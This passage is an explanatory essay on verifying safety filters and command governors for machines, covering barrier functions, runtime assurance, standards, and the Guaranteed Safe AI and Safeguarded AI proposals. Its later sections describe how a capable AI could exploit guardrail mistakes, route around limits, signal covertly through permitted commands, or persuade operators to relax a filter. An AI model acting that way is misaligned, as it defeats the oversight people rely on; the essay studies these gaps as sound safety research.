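A proof can settle the claims about the safe set and most of the claim about the software. It cannot show that the error bound covers the real machine, because it assumes that its description of the machine is accurate. On the F-16 flights that Singletary and colleagues report, for example, the load slightly exceeded 4 g, which was impossible in the filter's model.

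### Safe sets with flat sides

When the system and its limits are linear, the safe set has flat sides, and linear programming can check it exactly. To confirm that no state in the set breaks a limit, the designer calculates the largest value the limited output takes anywhere in the set. To confirm that the set is invariant, the designer does the same for the outputs one step later. The slider's push is *v* − *x*, which halves at each step under a constant command, so its largest value in the set is 1 now and 0.5 one step later, both within the limit.

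The same calculation finds redundant inequalities, as in the earlier method for deciding how many future steps to check. For the slider, the next step adds only *v* − *x* ≤ 2, which is redundant because *v* − *x* is already at most 1. Deleting it does not change the set, so every proof about the set still holds. Dropping inequalities that are only nearly redundant, as engineers did for the fuel cell, changes the set and requires a new argument.

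Linear programming also produces a certificate, a list of multipliers that shows how the known inequalities combine to give the new one. For the slider, multiplying *v* − *x* ≤ 1 by one half gives (*v* − *x*)/2 ≤ 0.5. An auditor can check this arithmetic by hand without trusting the software that found the multiplier.

### Curved safe sets

For nonlinear systems, sum-of-squares programming searches for an algebraic proof. A sum of squares can never be negative, so rewriting an expression as one proves that the expression is never negative either. Suppose a machine and its controller together follow

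$$\dot x = -x + \tfrac12 x^3$$

and *x* has to stay between −1 and 1. With the barrier function *h* = 1 − *x*² and α = 2, the barrier condition is $\dot h + 2h \ge 0$. Multiplying out gives

$$\dot h + 2h = 2 - x^4 = 1 + (1+x^2)\,h.$$

Inside the safe set, *h* is never negative, and both 1 and 1 + *x*² are sums of squares, so the expression is at least 1 at every state in the set.

This works only for polynomials. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which verifies combinations of barriers, assumes that the machine's equations are polynomials. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) also allows other equations if the designer replaces them with polynomial approximations. The proof then applies to the approximation, so the designer needs a margin for the approximation error. For example, if sin *x* is replaced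 with *x* − *x*³/6 for angles up to 1 radian, the error is at most about 0.008.

A satisfiability solver instead searches for a counterexample, a state in the safe set from which no allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. The designer usually works out the best action for each state first, so that the solver only has to search over states. For the robot with weak brakes, the best action is full braking. If the rule limits the robot's speed to 0.5(*d* − 1), a solver could return the state described earlier, 7 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, where following the rule takes more braking than the robot has. If the designer also limits the speed to 2 m/s, no counterexample remains.

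One such solver, dReal, can handle functions such as sines and exponentials, but only to within a small tolerance. If it finds no counterexample, none exists, but it may return a false counterexample where the condition holds by a margin smaller than the tolerance. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) notes that false counterexamples can appear near the machine's resting point when the designer also wants to prove stability. It therefore verifies a small region around that point separately and uses the solver everywhere else.

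Designers can also check a barrier at sampled states, as in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025). The check covers the states between samples only if the designer knows how sharply the checked quantity can change. If it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.01 of a sample, a margin of 0.02 at each sample is enough. The paper notes that verification can use a different constant from design to limit how fast the barrier may change, so a barrier that fails with the original constant may pass with another.

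### Neural barriers

A neural-network barrier function has no short formula to rearrange, and satisfiability solvers become very slow as networks grow. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of states into small pieces. For each piece, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the machine's motion.

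Suppose that in one piece the network's slope lies between 1 and 1.2, and the state changes at a rate between −0.5 and −0.4. The barrier then falls by at most 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per second. With α = 1, the condition holds throughout the piece if the barrier's value is always at least 0.6. If the value could be as low as 0.5, the result is inconclusive, because the steepest slope, the fastest motion and the lowest value may not occur at the same state. The method then splits the piece in two and checks each half with tighter bounds. It can also prove that a barrier is invalid, which gives the designer a counterexample for retraining.

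On two test problems, each with a network of two hidden layers of 64 units, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The largest network they verified had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, or roughly 66,000 parameters. Verifying it took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out. But another network with only two layers of 64 units took 2,147 seconds and more than three million pieces, so the difficulty depends on the problem as well as the size of the network. Vertovec and colleagues used a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory, so current hardware should be able to handle larger networks. Faster hardware helps less with additional state variables, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

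### Does the model fit the machine?

An engineer can only support an error bound with measurements. Conformal calibration turns measurements into a bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The engineer runs *n* independent trials and records the largest error in each. If the permitted failure rate is δ, the bound is the *k*-th smallest of those errors, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

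and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trials and a failure rate of 5 percent, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.21 m/s, a new run in the same conditions has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.21 m/s at any point. The guarantee covers a whole run, so it avoids the weakness of the per-step guarantees described earlier.

However, the 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 trials that the engineer might have collected, and a set with unusually small errors gives a bound that is too small. If the engineer uses the largest of the 99 errors as the bound, an average of 1 percent of new runs will exceed it, but the engineer can be only 63 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. For 95 percent confidence, the engineer would need about 300 trials, as in the earlier test of a learned controller.

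Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, combined a proof with this kind of test. For each step along a simulated car's route, they calculated a set of states from which some allowed input would take the car safely into the next set despite disturbances. A theorem guarantees that such an input exists, but not that a neural network will output it. They therefore trained a network to steer towards the middle of the next set, then used conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee for its performance. That guarantee applies to the simulated car, so a real car would need its own trials.

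Conditions can also change after the trials, as when tyres wear or a sensor drifts. A runtime monitor checks for signs that an assumption no longer holds. In the earlier example, the model predicted that the slider would be between 1.5 and 1.6. A reading of 1.9 from a sensor accurate to within 0.1 would put the slider between 1.8 and 2.0, which contradicts the prediction. The model, the disturbance bound or the sensor must then be wrong, but the reading does not show which. The governor's proof no longer applies, so the machine needs a fallback that is safe without the failed assumption. The monitor misses errors too small to cause a contradiction.

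Hobbs and colleagues describe simpler checks, such as a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and a test that incoming data are within a reasonable range. The F-16's ground collision system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because faulty navigation data could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

### From formulas to software

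A programmer can turn a correct formula into a faulty program. For example, the basic governor's formula for κ skips inequalities with a zero denominator. A program without that exception would divide by zero whenever the last command equalled the request.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such discrepancies in runtime monitors. NASA engineers write the monitors in a specialized language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into the general-purpose language C. The tool tries to prove that each translated program behaves exactly like the original.

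One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 degrees. In Copilot the temperatures form an endless sequence, while the C program stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest each time. The tool proves that the two versions match at the start. It then proves that if they match before a step, they trigger the same actions during that step and still match afterwards, so by induction they match at every step.

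When Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, they found several compiler errors, which the developers have since fixed. For instance, the C version of a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for an input of 0, when it should have returned 0. A governor that used this function to set the direction of a change to its command could have changed the command when no change was needed.

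The proof still relies on other software, including the compiler that turns the C program into machine code. For decimal arithmetic, the tool shows that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are harmless. A rounding error could put a governor's command just outside the safe set, so the designer should leave a small margin. The tool also can't determine whether the engineers specified the right monitor.

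Engineers need separate evidence that a governor runs fast enough. NASA's Langley Research Center flew monitors with these proofs on drones, where they warned of dangerous changes of mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Randomized tests and measurements indicated that the monitors stayed within their time and memory bounds, but such methods can miss the slowest case. Timing is easier to verify for a simple governor. The pendulum governor with 18 inequalities needs 153 arithmetic operations per update, so an engineer who knows the processor can calculate an upper limit on the time each update takes.

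Worst-case computing time is harder to bound for filters that solve a new planning problem at every step. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a challenge for predictive filters with nonlinear models. If a new plan isn't ready in time, the filter can continue with the last plan it found to be safe, but the designer still has to prove that the switch to the old plan happens on time.

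### Verifying the filter instead of the AI

Engineers can seldom prove that a large neural network will control a machine safely, and runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof. Its best-known design, Simplex, has an unverified controller that normally runs the machine, a verified fallback controller, and a verified switch between them. At each step, the switch predicts the state that the requested action would lead to. It then checks whether the fallback could keep the machine safe from that state, either by looking that state up in a set of safe states calculated in advance or by simulating the fallback. If the fallback could, the switch allows the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

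The predictive filter interferes less than a Simplex switch, but its software is harder to verify. In the earlier example of the robot 6 metres from the wall, the filter braked at only about 0.81 m/s². A Simplex switch would apply full braking immediately, and the robot would stop 1.5 metres from the wall.

As with other action filters, the guarantee does not depend on how the main controller chooses its actions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they update the controller.

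Testing the main controller can be impractical by comparison. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, and engineers would have to start again each time they retrained the controller.

Even the fallback can include unverified parts. A neural network can generate a recovery manoeuvre, as long as a verified check confirms that it breaks no limit and ends in a safe set. If the network generates no manoeuvre that passes, the machine follows the last one that did. A check that simulates the manoeuvre only at separate moments could miss a violation between them. Designers can reduce this risk by using smaller time steps or tightening the limits.

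A command governor relies on the machine's ordinary controller to carry out its fallback, so engineers have to verify that controller as well as the governor, or at least bound the controller's errors. Only the source of the commands can be left entirely unverified.

Both designs still depend on sensors and perception. Engineers handle this by giving each component a contract. For example, the perception system's contract might require distances accurate to within 0.1 metres, and the proof for the governor would assume that accuracy. Someone still has to show that the perception system meets its contract. If that system is a neural network, the evidence is usually statistical, so the assurance for the whole car is statistical too.

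Verified fallbacks can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most critical danger first. The aircraft might cross a forbidden map boundary while avoiding the ground, even though each fallback would have worked alone. They present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the main controller.

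### What the standards ask for

The standards organization ASTM International has published F3269, a standard written specifically for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first version used the Simplex design and the second allowed other kinds of filter. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two versions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. It also calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove the properties of neural controllers directly.

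Road vehicles and machinery come under broader rules on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. Hess and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined how safety filters fit these rules. The general standard, IEC 61508, recommends mathematical proof for safety-related systems, especially those that must be most reliable. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that can cause harm without any fault, such as a braking system that fails to recognize an unusual vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including supervisory logic that keeps the AI's behaviour within predefined limits. IEC 62061 adapts the general standard to machinery, and the EU's Machinery Regulation sets binding requirements for machinery.

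These standards require developers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues write the risk as a product of four factors:

$$A_H = P_{S|C}\cdot P_{C|E}\cdot P_{E|HB}\cdot R_{HB}.$$

The factors, from right to left, are the rate of hazardous behaviour, the chance that it leads to a critical event, the chance that the system cannot control that event, and the chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. A safety filter mainly reduces the chance that the system cannot control the event.

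Suppose a machine behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, a tenth of those cases become critical, a fifth of the critical events are uncontrollable, and half of the uncontrolled events cause severe harm. The machine then causes severe harm once per 100,000 hours. If a filter reduced the uncontrollable share from a fifth to one in 1,000, the rate would fall to once per 20 million hours. A perfect filter would reduce the rate to zero, but Hess and colleagues call this an idealization. However good the proof is, the uncontrollable share cannot fall below 1 percent if the sensors miss one critical event in 100 and the machine cannot control those events.

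Hess and colleagues conclude that safety filters fit the requirement to reduce risk and the recommendation to monitor AI and intervene when necessary. They also expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a class of similar situations. But their analysis is conceptual and does not follow a product through certification. Developers would still have to identify the hazards and define the conditions in which the machine may operate, since a filter enforces only the limits it is given. Proving that a safe set is invariant can also take about as much work as validating the original controller, so it is unclear how much certification effort a filter would save.

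## Would the approach hold for AI more capable than its governor?

A governor's proof covers every command that anyone could send, so in one respect the sender's ability makes no difference. Take the robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, with a governor that caps its approach speed at 0.5(*d* − 1). If the robot starts at a distance $d_0$ of more than 1 metre, then after *t* seconds

$$d(t) - 1 \ \ge\ (d_0 - 1)\,e^{-0.5t}.$$

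The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero. The worst possible sequence of requests is a constant demand for full speed, which takes little intelligence to produce. If the model is right, even a superintelligent AI could not find a sequence that brings the robot closer.

Statistical guarantees don't hold for an AI that searches for a guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a learned guardrail misses one harmful action in 10,000 during tests, and nobody chose the test actions to get past it. An AI that could predict the guardrail's mistakes might propose only the harmful actions that get through, and the miss rate would then be close to 100 percent. *Human-AI Safety* argues that learned filters will grow stronger as AI models do, because both use the same technology. Stronger filters may make fewer mistakes, but their test results still wouldn't apply to an AI that searches for the remaining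 ones.

### Routes outside the model

The proof covers only the robot's distance from the wall, so the robot could still push a trolley into the wall while staying 1.5 metres away. The proof also assumes that the wall stays where it is, that the distance sensor is accurate, and that nobody changes the 1-metre setting. A conventional route planner cannot exploit these gaps. A more capable AI might find that the limit blocks its goal and look for another way to reach it, such as persuading the operator to relax the limit. The designer can add the trolley to the list of outputs, but only after thinking of it. To cover every way around the limit, the designer would have to be at least as good at anticipating them as the AI is at finding them.

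Permitted commands also carry information, which can have effects that the model omits. If a governor accepts any of 100 speeds and updates ten times a second, the choice of speeds could encode about 66 bits per second for anyone watching the robot. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests accepting an AI's solution only with a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. An ordinary governor instead lets the AI choose any command within the limits.

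### Dynamic safety envelopes

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) looked for limits that could work on systems nobody can model completely. People are too slow to approve each decision a machine-learning system makes, and slowing the system to human speed removes much of the reason for using it.

One existing alternative is a provable envelope. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, lets the driving software follow any policy as long as the car could stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as physically possible. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, and the rear car takes half a second to react, it needs a gap of 15 metres. Cars that all obey the rules provably never collide. The other alternative is a circuit breaker, like the limits on price movements in financial markets. It needs no model of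 the market, but gives much weaker assurance as a result.

A dynamic envelope lies between the two. An automated system monitors conditions and sets limits, which people can review at their own pace while the governed system keeps working at full speed. Manheim's example is software that automatically bans propaganda accounts. If the accounts' behaviour suddenly changes, which could mean someone is manipulating the software, the monitor pauses the bans or keeps the new data out of training until a person has looked at it.

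Manheim intended the proposal for narrow machine learning, called it "essentially a stop-gap measure", and concedes that it does not scale to general intelligence, because a system aware of the constraints can try to design policies that avoid them. A proof covering every way of avoiding the constraints would remove this weakness, but a dynamic envelope has no such proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

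Some prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend safety proofs to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the model. A governor already has all three: the machine's equations, the set *Y* of permitted outputs and the test for the admissible set. The proposal is broader in scope, with examples including household robots, medical diagnosis and climate engineering.

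Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot show that an AI at this level is safe, partly because the AI might recognize a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

The guarantee can allow some risk. Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, points out that the specification can include probabilities of harm. The verifier might show, for instance, that the chance of a blackout stays below a set figure.

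### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on facts about the user and the world that no short formula contains. If the governor instead limits something easier to measure, that measure may stop tracking harm once an AI optimizes against it. For example, an AI could meet a limit on the number of complaints by making complaints difficult to file.

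Limits do have an advantage over goals here. The researchers require specifications that can, at least in principle, be satisfied completely, so that the AI gains nothing by pushing further. For example, a robot 3 metres from the wall is as acceptable as one 30 metres away. It can also be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly the correct classification of every street scene, but a rule against hitting anything is much easier to write.

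### Can anyone validate the world model?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

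Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the proof can take the model's uncertainty into account, for example by assuming that the model has at most a small chance of being wrong at each step. Such a guarantee weakens quickly over a long run, like the per-step guarantees described earlier. A bigger difficulty is that this assumed limit on error has to hold in the situations the AI brings about. A capable AI may bring about situations that nobody has seen before, and the researchers advise assuming that it will.

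Ammann's better answer is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Governors use the same idea when they allow for every disturbance in a bounded set, but allowing for so much also makes them conservative. Ammann suggests screening viruses by checking whether any of their proteins could help them enter human cells, and notes that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

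The same method can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, like the range of responses in *Human-AI Safety*. If the set omits the behaviour of an operator who does whatever the AI suggests, the guarantee depends on the AI never finding such an operator. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could build such a set for human psychology, and the essay offers no method.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, so that the agents can detect and correct deviations as they operate. This research proposal would not settle whether the model includes every route that matters.

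### Do physical systems resist proof?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, stresses that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that bugs would not cause its landing software to fail. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent.

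Biology is harder still. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We are therefore far from being able to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person. Dickson adds that even a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer would not show that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes.

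Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for provably safe DNA synthesizers. Omohundro replied that they had not proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe for humans. Instead, a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesizer would reject everything else. Verifying the gatekeeper would be easy and would not require a model of the biology, since it only compares sequences with a list. But this approach gives up the more ambitious aim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* of having an AI verify that the risk from any given sequence is acceptably low. The board has to make that judgement instead, and the machine still needs protection against tampering.

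Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a large neural network has far too many parameters to verify. This objection is weaker against a gatekeeper, which checks the AI's output and, like a governor, doesn't need to examine how the AI produced it.

### Narrow domains and an upper limit

In reply to such criticisms, Ammann restricts the approach to domains with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The essay excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and also chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach is meant for AI too dangerous to interact with directly, but not for AI so capable that it could discover and exploit new physical principles, which would invalidate any model based on the known ones.

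Hatfield-Dodds responded that advocates describe closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, and general AI when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the broader claims. A governor on an electricity grid can keep an AI's commands from overloading the lines, however capable the AI is, but it does not limit what the same AI writes in an email. Governors for closed domains are still valuable. Ammann expects that using them to secure critical infrastructure would reduce the damage that a hostile person or an AI outside human control could do.

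### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme's original aim was to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme cancelled a plan to train specialized AI models because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the plan went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become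 less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. The agency is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. It says rapid progress disproved its assumption that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper protects only the systems behind it, so it offers little protection if anyone can use a powerful model without one.

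The programme, which ends in 2027, will provide less evidence than originally planned about whether guarantees can work for AI that controls physical systems, though none of this shows that the mathematics failed. The evidence for verified software is better. Ammann notes that in an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

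### Who sets the limits

Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The limits are an input to the proof, so the value of the guarantee depends on whoever sets them.

A turbine's manufacturer knows how hot it can safely get, and its operator knows that people cross the yard at noon. A regulator should perhaps be involved too, because neither of them suffers all the harm from an accident that injures a bystander. Manheim suggests that a government regulator or an industry consortium could control a safety envelope, since the envelope is separate from the system it limits. For example, traffic authorities could set the minimum following distance for every self-driving car. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and they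 point out that outsiders can examine and dispute a written specification. In a thesis, Ammann describes combining the preferences of people who accept different levels of risk as an open problem.

*Human-AI Safety* lists four sources for an AI's limits: rules that society agrees on and designers encode, common sense that a model has absorbed in training, direct feedback from a user, and needs that the AI infers from a user's behaviour. Using inferred needs can make the limits fit the individual better, but it also lets the governed AI help set its own limits, which is a poor arrangement if the governor is meant to protect against that AI's mistakes.

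### When limits conflict or change

Limits can conflict even when each is reasonable. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, a car may cross the line to avoid a child. The car first finds the actions that violate the top rule least, then chooses among those by the next rule, and so on down the list. With a single weighted penalty, enough small gains on minor rules can outweigh a serious violation. The researchers also want a backup system with a shorter list of core limits for when conditions no longer match the world model.

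Tightening a limit during operation can make a safe state unsafe. Suppose the robot with weak brakes is travelling at 3 m/s and is 5.5 metres from the wall, so that braking immediately would only just stop it at the 1-metre limit. If someone then changes the limit to 2 metres, the robot will overshoot the new limit by a metre whatever the governor does. A third of a second's warning would have given it enough room to stop, so a governor should phase in a stricter limit no faster than the machine can adapt.

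Relaxing a limit doesn't cause this problem, because every command that was safe for the machine under the old limit is still safe under the new one. But it removes protection, so the procedure for relaxing limits needs to be as secure as the governor. *Human-AI Safety* is optimistic only if unauthorized people cannot remove or alter the filter. Access controls can help prevent this, but they don't stop a capable AI from persuading an authorized person to make the change.
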